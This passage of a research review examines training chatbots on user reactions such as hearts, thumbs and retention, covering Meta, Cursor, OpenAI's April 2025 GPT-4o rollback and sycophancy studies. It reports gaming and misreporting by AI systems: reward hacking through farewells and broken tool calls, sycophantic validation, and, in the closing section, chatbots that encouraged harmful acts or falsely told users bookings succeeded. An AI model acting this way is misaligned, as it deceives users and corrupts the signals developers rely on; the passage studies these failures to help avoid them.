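In the worst cases, a user of the aggressive version typed gibberish several times, and each time the chatbot wished them well and said goodbye. Han and colleagues found this most often after unclear messages. Perhaps these messages contained no specific request, so there was no useful candidate to rank above a warm farewell.

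They report no visible reward hacking in the moderate version because they did not see it repeat itself in this way. But its use of "bye" nearly tripled, and in one of their examples it answers a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you" and a wish for a wonderful day. The moderate version had about a third of the aggressive version's gain in hearts, but more than 60% of its increase in "bye".

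The word "bye" accounts for little of the rise in hearts. If replies with "bye" kept getting twice as many hearts as the average reply did before, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the total. Most of the 28% rise probably came from a warmer tone. The team found more exclamation marks and cheerful language, and a sentiment classifier rated the replies as more positive. The average length of replies changed by only 1% or 2%. "Bye" was easy to count, but other habits that win hearts without helping anyone may be harder to notice.

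### Refusals and false answers

P[Love] also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users seldom put a heart on a refusal. The team tried to remove such examples with a safety classifier, but this helped only marginally, so they kept the data largely unfiltered and relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias.

Other user signals have the same problem. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) compares conversations in which a model refused a request with conversations in which the same model answered a nearly identical one. Thirteen combinations of model and dataset gave precise estimates. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who wrote again by 3 to 17 percentage points, and the other six showed no clear effect. A reward model trained to predict whether users write again would also learn to penalise refusals in many cases.

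User feedback may not distinguish a justified refusal from an unjustified one. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports a user study in which direct refusals caused the most negative reactions. The way the chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found a reply, while the intent behind the request explained almost none. Developers therefore need to judge separately which requests the chatbot should refuse.

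P[Love] was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. The team found that people gave hearts to factual answers they believed were correct, but a user who asks a question often cannot tell a right answer from a confident wrong one. If both get hearts, the reward model cannot learn the difference from them. The team concluded that P[Love] was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

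Training a model to sound warmer can make it less accurate. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports on five language models trained on replies rewritten to sound warmer. Their error rates on factual and medical questions were 7.4 percentage points higher on average than the original models', and the gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. Three models trained on cold, direct rewrites of the same conversations did about as well as the originals or better, so retraining alone does not explain the errors.

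It is unknown whether Meta AI made more mistakes, because Ibrahim and colleagues did not train on hearts and the Meta team did not publish factual accuracy for its three versions. The risk of mistakes is greatest in emotional conversations, where hearts also rose most. Standard tests might miss these mistakes, because four of the five warm models did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

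### Lower weights, hard limits and more signals

Han and colleagues tried several weights to find an acceptable balance. They preferred the moderate version, which kept most of the helpfulness score. Lowering the weight reduces the incentive to write farewells but does not correct the score that creates it. The method also depends on someone noticing the problem, and the team says reading replies by hand is too slow and imprecise to find subtler changes.

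For future work, they suggest making a high helpfulness score a condition for any reward from P[Love]. Suppose a user says hello and one candidate response is a charming farewell. In a weighted sum, a high enough P[Love] score can make up for low helpfulness. With the condition, the farewell gets no reward from P[Love] if its helpfulness score is too low, however likely it is to receive a heart. The same farewell could still win after the user has said goodnight, provided that the helpfulness reward model scores it differently in the two situations.

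Xu and colleagues had already tested hard limits of this kind on other tasks. With ordinary reinforcement learning, their model's results on coding tests fell sharply partway through training, while the version with limits kept improving. But it is easier to check whether code works than whether a farewell is welcome, so the limits may be less reliable for conversation.

The team also proposes using more user signals, including retention and trust. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, tried a version of this for Ash, a mental health chatbot. Their reward model predicts 39 things about each user, such as whether they will gain an insight, complain or return within a few days. Some predictions cover the same behaviour over different lengths of time. In tests with simulated users, rewarding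 only signs of a good relationship with the chatbot, such as agreement and appreciation, raised predicted retention 97% as much as a broader combination did. But these users wrote shorter messages and disclosed less about themselves.

The broader combination avoided this when Zhu and colleagues used it to choose among finished replies. When they used it as the reward for reinforcement learning, the chatbot's replies grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much, and simulated users agreed less and disengaged more, the opposite of what the reward favoured. Training instead on pairs of high- and low-scoring replies improved retention in a live test. Adding signals can therefore help, but a score that works for choosing replies needs testing again once a developer trains on it.

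## Meta's character chatbots: user signals in a secondary role

Another team at Meta gave users' reactions only a secondary role in training. Nie and colleagues released 15 versions of the language model behind the characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from annotators who compared pairs of replies, while predictions of user behaviour only helped to choose training examples. Most of the publicly released versions increased engagement, but one failed after the team optimised its reward too hard. None of the live tests measured whether users were better off.

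### The cycle behind each version

Seven versions preceded the public launch in July 2024, and eight followed between August 2024 and March 2025. Each cycle began with conversations from the latest version. The team filtered out unsafe and private material, removed near-duplicates, and limited each character to 3% of the conversations so that a few popular characters would not dominate. Annotators then compared replies, and the team used their choices to train new reward models.

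The team first trained the language model to imitate examples that included high-scoring replies from best-of-N selection. It then used Direct Preference Optimization for small fixes to safety and style, followed by reinforcement learning to raise the reward. The final A/B test usually sent about 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the current one for seven days.

The team measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the share of days on which a user engaged, averaged over all users. Depth is the average amount of engagement over the week among users who engaged at all. An appendix gives "total sends", presumably the number of messages a user sent, as an example of such an amount.

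Nie and colleagues published only percentage changes. If users were active two days a week on average, the largest gain in breadth (8.8%) would raise that to 2.18 days. If active users sent 50 messages a week, the largest gain in depth (19.4%) would raise that to about 60.

Depth can also rise because light users leave, as average conversation length can on Chai's app. Breadth would then fall, so a rise in both measures is better evidence than a rise in depth alone.

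### Why comparisons supplied the main reward

Annotators either read an existing conversation or chatted with a character, then chose the more engaging of two replies. The reward model that guided reinforcement learning scores each reply. As with Meta AI's helpfulness score, the difference between two scores gives the probability that an annotator would prefer the first reply, and training raises the probability of the choices annotators made. Anything that affects both scores equally, such as the topic or the user's mood, cancels out because only the difference matters.

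Models trained on reactions to single replies, such as Meta AI's P[Love], don't have this advantage. Nie and colleagues give a more practical reason for preferring annotators. User signals remained noisy despite extensive filtering, whereas the team could control the quality and mix of the annotators' comparisons.

The comparisons were noisy too. The latest reward model the team reports agreed with annotators on only 65% of pairs from their live chats. Earlier reward models scored between 50% and 55% on live-chat pairs collected after their training, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The team therefore needed new comparisons in each cycle.

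Reinforcement learning also worked better with recent user messages. In one A/B test, the team compared training on messages sent to the latest version of the model with training on messages sent to earlier versions. The recent messages produced 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth.

### What the user signals rewarded

The team trained models to predict five things a user might do after a reply: continue within ten minutes, add a heart, give a thumbs-up, give a thumbs-down, or write feedback. It kept only the models for continuing and thumbs-up, which it found the most consistent and reliable. In a small study, both ranked versions in largely the same way as the reward model trained on annotators' comparisons.

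That agreement is reassuring, but it also means these two signals may add little that annotators had missed. Their scores rose overall from version 7 to version 12, even though version 12 was the one that failed with live users.

Nie and colleagues concluded that even these signals were unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning, partly because of the bias against clarifying questions described in the first section. Another reason is that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, so a model trained on thumbs-up can learn to favour flattery and farewells, as happened with hearts on Meta AI.

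The proportion of positive labels varied widely between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images, so a reward model could score well by recognising the kind of conversation. The models also relied too much on signs of satisfaction in earlier turns.

Such errors can change which candidate reply ranks first when one of them makes the conversation resemble a more popular kind. Suppose romantic conversations get the most thumbs-up and a user asks a character for a picture of a beach. A flirtatious reply may then score higher than one that provides the picture.

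The team therefore used the two signals only as additional scores when ranking candidates for the training set. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the language model towards whatever raises the reward, so it can exploit a flaw in the score much further than a single round of selection can. But selection does not remove the bias, because the next version is still trained on the winning replies. Nie and colleagues report no live test with and without the user signals, so we don't know how much the signals contributed to the gains.

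### Length, emoji and stock phrases

Annotators' choices can also teach a reward model to favour superficial features. If annotators often prefer the longer of two replies because it contains more detail, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. The team therefore filtered out pairs whose replies differed too much in length or number of emoji. It also checked whether certain features were more common in chosen replies than in rejected ones, and tracked those features in the language model's output after each stage of training.

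These checks covered stock phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown", which the chatbot overused. The team removed or reduced these phrases in the training data, which cut repetitive phrases in live traffic by 60%. Average reply length fell from 67.8 tokens (words or word fragments) in version 8 to 44.8 in version 15, so longer replies do not explain the gains in engagement.

Emoji were harder to control. In one experiment, the team deleted all emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so the reward model could not reward them directly. The average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues attribute this to language models imitating the style of earlier turns in the conversation. They now clean the conversations used in training as well as the reward model's data.

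Imitation explains why emoji appear in replies, but not why they became more frequent while they were hidden from the reward model. The reward model may have given higher scores to the enthusiastic wording that often accompanies emoji. Removing emoji from the earlier turns as well during training would have helped to separate the two explanations.

### One failure in eight live tests

The table shows the live results for the eight public versions, with approximate 95% margins. The last two columns give the win rate, which is the share of messages for which the annotator-trained reward model preferred the new version's reply to the previous version's. The internal messages come from staff and contractors who tested the chatbot, and the other messages come from ordinary users.

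| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Win rate, internal messages | Win rate, user messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.38 ± 1.33% | +3.5 ± 4.4% | 49.7% | 52.2% |
| 9 | +1.73 ± 1.03% | +1.4 ± 4.5% | 59.4% | 53.6% |
| 10 | +2.09 ± 1.16% | +3.8 ± 3.5% | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| 11 | +4.47 ± 1.01% | +18.2 ± 2.5% | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| 12 | +0.05 ± 0.44% | −2.9 ± 2.7% | 43.7% | 70.7% |
| 13 | +2.12 ± 0.56% | +19.4 ± 2.3% | 57.3% | 58.8% |
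| 14 | +8.8 ± 2.4% | +11.2 ± 3.9% | 57.3% | 68.1% |
| 15 | +0.41 ± 0.53% | +5.0 ± 1.0% | 50.3% | 55.7% |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but their figures show six, because breadth fell slightly with version 8. Only four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14) improved both measures by more than the margins of error.

Some of these gains came from images rather than better replies. Version 9 introduced images on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% compared with a text-only version, about as much as version 9's entire gain. In version 10 the chatbot could also send images unprompted, which the team calls the main source of that version's improvement.

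Version 12 had the highest win rate on user messages, but breadth did not improve and depth fell. The team concluded that reinforcement learning had pushed the language model towards replies that the reward model could not judge reliably. It also cited this failure as a reason to keep user signals out of reinforcement learning, but did not make clear whether version 12's reward included those signals. If it did not, the failure shows that developers can over-optimise annotators' comparisons too.

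The team then capped win rates at 65%, with 60% as the ideal, and says later versions stayed within the cap. But version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user messages, and it also had the largest gain in breadth. The cap would have ruled out versions 11 and 14, two of the three most successful, if it had been applied to user messages.

Nie and colleagues also watch for a large gap between the two win rates, which looks like a better warning. The gap was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other version. The internal win rate was also informative on its own, since the three versions with no clear gain in breadth had the three lowest rates and the other five all scored above 57%. This pattern could be luck, because there were only eight versions and nobody predicted it, but a developer can check both win rates before exposing users to a new version.

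Version 13's record 19.4% gain in depth may partly reflect version 12's failure. If version 12 was the baseline in that test, version 13 improved on version 11 by about 16%.

### Better annotation, the same goal

The annotators chose the more engaging reply, and the live tests measured engagement. Careful comparisons can therefore correct errors in users' clicks, but they cannot show whether more engagement is good for users.

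Like Chai's safeguards, those that Nie and colleagues describe can stop a harmful reply but do not show how months of use affect people. Automatic classifiers check characters, users' messages and the chatbot's replies. The system blocks any new character that fails a required safety rule, and people review uncertain or reported ones. A new model must pass automatic tests and red teaming before release, and privacy filters remove identifying information from the training data.

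*Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026) reported in January that Meta was pausing teenagers' access to the characters worldwide while it developed a version for them. The pause also covers people who claim to be adults but whom Meta's age-prediction technology identifies as probable teenagers, according to the company's *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025, later updated).

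A randomised trial shows that a chatbot's appeal to users can diverge from its effect on their wellbeing. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) started from Llama 3.1 70B, as Meta's character team did. They adjusted the model's internal activations to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version to talk with for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

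In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a scale of 0 to 100, than the versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth session, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. If the decline was steady, the advantage would have averaged about 10 points over the first five sessions. A week-long test would therefore miss most of the decline, and an annotator who compares replies in a single sitting would miss all of it.

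People who talked to the relationship-seeking versions also felt sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. After four weeks, their emotional and social health was no better than in the group with the colder versions. The margins of error rule out an average difference of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. But the study fixed how often people talked to the chatbot, so it could not detect harm from a chatbot that makes people talk more.

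*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a rival service, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. The users chose for themselves how much to use the service. Those who used the chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others reported lower wellbeing.

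The associations were small. Intensity one standard deviation above average at the first survey was associated, through continued use, with later wellbeing about 0.03 standard deviations lower. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with others and wellbeing at the same time, so unhappy people may have turned to chatbots. Neither study tested Meta's characters, but both are reasons not to treat a rise in breadth or depth as evidence of benefit.

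### Cursor trained its coding agent on users' reactions

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, uses user signals as a direct reward. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains Composer, an agent that edits users' code. Cursor releases a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, and tests for major regressions before releasing the next version. The cycle takes about five hours.

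This produced two cases of reward hacking. In one, Composer began to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command, and Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid calls. Those examples received no reward or penalty, while failed attempts were penalized. Training therefore made valid calls less likely on hard tasks, which probably made broken calls relatively more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

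In the second case, Composer asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. If an accepted edit earns 1, a rejected edit −1 and a question 0, then an edit with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of −0.2. Asking a question therefore scores better, even if the request was clear. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Meta's data had the opposite bias, because users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question. Whether user feedback encourages too many or too few questions depends on how the developer scores a turn that has not yet produced a result.

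Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users than in simulations, but more likely to be caught, because people trying to finish their work will complain. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. It is easier to come close to meeting that condition in coding than in companionship. Cursor can check later whether an edit remains in the user's code, although a user may keep an edit because she has not noticed a bug in it.

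Training on reactions can also teach a model to make fewer suggestions. Cursor had earlier used the method on Tab, its model for suggesting code as people type. The new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same amount of typing, users would therefore accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and see fewer unwanted ones.

For Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues report that edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, but they give no margins of error. The response delay also fell by 10.3%, which may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages, since delays alone had shortened conversations on Chai's app.

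## ChatGPT in April 2025: thumbs data and the sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Its training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version praised bad ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. Users complained, which is how Jackson and colleagues at Cursor expect live users to expose reward hacking, but only after the update had done well in an A/B test. OpenAI believes the thumbs reward contributed to the problem, but it had changed several things at once and did not isolate the effect of each.

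### From release to rollback

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

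OpenAI had published a shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, according to FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025). At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI says the model flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes someone who jokingly proposed opening a cafe for soggy cereal. ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential.

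The rollback did not remove the problem entirely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. The company did not want to go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. Few of these cases can be blamed on the April update alone, since it was live for less than a week and some of the conversations began before it.

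### How several small changes can tip a reward

OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several rewards. These measure such things as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. How the trained model responds depends on which rewards OpenAI includes and how it weights them.

The April update added the thumbs reward and changed how the model used memory and newer data, among other things. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. Combined, they weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and so probably amplified the shift. It does not explain what the primary reward measured or how much weight the thumbs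 reward received.

Changes that are harmless one at a time can do this when combined. As an invented example, suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the original rewards score a frank reply 0.10 above a flattering one. Three changes to training each shift the comparison 0.04 towards flattery. With any one of them, the frank reply still scores higher by 0.06, so a team that tests each change separately would see no problem. With any two, the frank reply is ahead by 0.02, but with all three the flattering reply is ahead by 0.02, and training starts to make flattery more common.

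In this example, removing the thumbs reward would fix the model, but so would removing either of the other changes. The thumbs reward can therefore be necessary for the problem without being enough to cause it on its own.

The published accounts differ on how much the thumbs data was to blame. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at OpenAI examined what went into the update and "discovered the culprit", which was too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI's own wording is more cautious. Its two posts also don't quite match. In the first, OpenAI says it already used thumbs data to teach its models, but in the second it calls the thumbs reward an addition. Perhaps it had previously used the same data in another way.

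If the thumbs reward was new in April, some of the sycophancy must have come from elsewhere, because the March version was already too agreeable. The most direct test of the reward's effect would be to repeat the April training without it and compare the two models, but only OpenAI could do this.

### Why the A/B test approved the update

Before a release, OpenAI runs automatic tests of abilities and behaviour, safety tests, hands-on trials by its own experts and a small A/B test. The automatic test results for the April update generally looked good, but none of the ones OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, whereas sycophancy put the users themselves at risk.

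Suitable tests for sycophancy already existed, and they did not depend on whether users enjoyed the reply. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five AI assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematics problems. They then repeated each request with an added sentence in which the user claimed to like or dislike the text. The assistants gave the same text more positive feedback when the user claimed to like it. In another test, the team answered correct replies with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and one assistant, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

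In the A/B test, OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it judged the update partly by the same kind of signal that had helped to train it. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, the training rewards flattery, and the extra thumbs-ups then count as an improvement in the test.

Suppose one user message in ten contains a mistake. The old version of the model always corrects it, while the new version agrees with the user half the time. Users give a thumbs-up to 60% of corrections, 80% of agreeable wrong answers and 70% of all other replies. The new version is wrong in 5% of its replies, but its approval rate is 70%, compared with 69% for the old version. With about 16,000 rated replies from each version, this difference would be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, and a larger test would only make the developer more confident in the worse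 version.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's engineers made many versions of the update and narrowed them down to a handful with the best scores on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The return rate matters because it was a separate measure from the thumbs data. In its first post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But HH had also done better on daily returns, so the company would not have detected the problem from that measure either. A much longer test might have produced a different result, as Chai's did when it compared its rankers after thirty days.

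OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and found that it felt off. OpenAI says some expert testers were concerned about tone and style but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. The reporters describe a clearer warning from the Model Behavior team, which they say found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

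OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against good results on automatic tests and a successful A/B test. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call". Although the impressions were subjective and came from few people, those people were judging the model's manner directly. OpenAI could not tell from the A/B result, which came from far more people, whether the new model was more helpful or more flattering.

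Users' complaints after the release are consistent with the A/B result, because the complaints came from the most vocal users and the test averaged over everyone who tried HH. A user may also enjoy a compliment in one reply but become suspicious when the model praises every question.

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied about 3,600 Reddit posts and 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Some users detected flattery by showing ChatGPT deliberately weak ideas or putting the same question to another chatbot. Others, especially people who were isolated or dealing with trauma, wanted and valued affirmation. The researchers found the posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so we cannot estimate from their sample how many users notice it. Users' memories of particular versions may also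 be unreliable. For example, one user recalled the April release as objective and later ones as sycophantic.

### Annotators reward agreement, and also truth

Sharma and colleagues had looked for the source of sycophancy in the comparisons used to train reward models. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful reply. They then used GPT-4 to compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs.

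The team then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. In their model, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃). Each φ is 1 if A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight of that feature, and σ converts the sum into a probability. This simple model predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not seen, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

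Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of a win, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

These two preferences conflict when the user is wrong. Suppose each on its own raises a reply's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. If the user's belief is true, a reply that agrees with it has both advantages and wins 62% of the time. If the belief is false, a truthful reply competing with an agreeable one wins only half the time, because the advantages cancel. A reward model trained on such data would look accurate in most conversations but be least reliable when the user needs to be corrected.

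To study that situation directly, the team collected 266 common misconceptions and, for each one, compared a persuasive reply that agreed with the user to replies that corrected the user. The reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic trained on a mix of human and AI judgements, scored the agreeable reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure exaggerates the bias, because the agreeable reply was the best of 4,096 attempts and the correction gave no explanation. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeable reply, but the agreeable reply still scored higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

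Crowdworkers showed a similar pattern. Five people judged each pair without internet access, and they tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging corrections of someone else's mistaken belief, and a user who is being corrected may well be less impartial.

Optimising for these preferences did not always increase sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies. As they increased the number of replies to pick from, the chosen reply became less likely to adopt the user's wrong answers or repeat the user's mistakes. But the chosen replies were still more sycophantic than those picked using the same reward model with a request for truthfulness added to the conversation it scored.

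By contrast, during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the assistant became more sycophantic in two ways, giving more biased feedback and repeating users' mistakes more often. It was already sycophantic before this stage, so earlier training had also contributed.

The source of the preferences may also matter. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) describes best-of-N selection with Starling-RM, a reward model trained only on AI-generated preferences. The feedback it selected became less sycophantic as N increased. One suggested explanation is that no human raters introduced their own bias, although the language model that generated the preferences itself tended to be sycophantic.

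### People rate flattering advice more highly

Those annotators were judging replies for a dataset, whereas thumbs ratings in ChatGPT come from people with a stake in the answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how people rate advice about their own behaviour. An earlier version (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments with 1,604 people, and the version in *Science* added a third, bringing the total to 2,405.

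The team first measured how often 11 language models approve of users' actions. It took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and kept only those where the forum's verdict was yes. The models nevertheless affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of a separate set of statements about harmful acts such as deception and forgery.

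In the first two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. The team also varied the reply's tone (warm or machine-like) in one experiment and its stated source (a person or an AI) in the other. In the third experiment, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that the team had made either sycophantic or not. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy in points on seven-point scales.

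| Effect of sycophantic replies | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

All these effects are statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis of participants' messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

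The difference in rated quality is not large. In the live chats, the margin of error on the 0.46-point difference implies that ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. A randomly chosen rating from the sycophantic group would therefore be higher than one from the other group roughly 59% of the time, counting ties as half. In a thumbs dataset, a difference of this size would be easy to overlook among the other reasons people like a reply, but because it is a bias, it would not average out with more ratings.

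Making the chatbot less gushing would not be enough to remove the bias, because sycophantic replies had a similar effect on people's judgement of the conflict whether they sounded warm or machine-like. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair, so they would have had no reason to mark it down for flattery.

Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The higher ratings may therefore partly reflect a dislike of criticism. In the live chats, nobody outside the conflict had judged who was at fault, so some participants who became more certain they were right may have been right. All participants were in the United States and rated a single session. The study also measured only whether they said they would return, though the daily returns to HH suggest that users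 of a real product behave the same way.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as grounds for blocking a release. It committed to blocking releases based on testers' impressions even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback, and promised to announce even small updates.

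These changes would probably have stopped HH. The new tests can detect sycophancy because OpenAI now knows to look for it. The company would again depend on testers to notice the next unwanted behavior that users like, and on managers to listen to those testers.

OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), posted in August, says the company cares less about how long users spend in ChatGPT than about whether they have done what they came for, and that less time is often a sign of success. On the April update, it says only that the company "changed how we use feedback" and is improving how it measures long-term usefulness. It does not say whether OpenAI still uses thumbs data as a reward.

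The company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. That is often reasonable, but people also returned more often to HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, but it is still poor evidence that someone is doing well.

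OpenAI also remained under commercial pressure. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI has since let users choose a friendlier personality, which gives them some control over how warm the model is.

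### Whether to keep the thumbs

OpenAI defends the use of thumbs data by arguing that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The BlenderBot data only partly support this, since crowdworkers judged that about half of the replies with a thumbs-down were good.

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, welcomed the company's openness but thought that including thumbs-up data was risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI's defence was about thumbs-down data, so a developer could accept both arguments and train only on thumbs down, but that would not remove the bias. If users press thumbs down on 3% of frank reviews of their work and 1% of flattering ones, a reward model trained only on thumbs down will still score flattery higher.

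Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, went further and argued that rewards should not come from users at all. A model that finds a loophole in a mathematics test passes with a wrong answer, but a loophole in user approval is a weakness in people, and training will teach the model to exploit it. The experiments in the next section test whether this happens with simulated users.

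Developers can also use users' reports to test a model without using them as a reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test of how often the new model made factual errors when responding in conversations where users had flagged such errors by earlier models. Its individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per reply.

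In this test, OpenAI uses user complaints to choose which conversations to examine, but the score depends on whether the claims are true, so a model cannot raise its score by pleasing the user. The test still misses errors that users don't notice, and an agreeable wrong answer is one of the errors they are least likely to report.

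## Training on simulated users: when approval can be won by manipulation

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on user approval alone. OpenAI's April 2025 update, by contrast, changed several things at once. Language models played the users, and the researchers instructed some of them to reward harmful advice, which the chatbots learned to give them. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such advice, the chatbot gave it to them and treated the rest much as it had before training. A later Anthropic study found that real users of its chatbot, Claude, rated potentially harmful conversations higher than average, but the study did not test the effect of training on those ratings.

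### How the simulated users gave approval

The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. In most experiments, another copy of the same model simulated the user. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

| Setting | Situation | What users rewarded | What the trained chatbot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user is tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal | Encouragement | Encouraged it and sometimes explained how |
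| Booking | The user wants a reservation, but the booking system fails | Not hearing about the failure | Claimed success, talked the user out of booking, or carried on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to do something risky | Replies that led to the risky action, which the user then enjoyed | Left out the dangers, so more users took the risk |
| Politics | The user asks a leading political question | Agreement | Agreed, however extreme the view |

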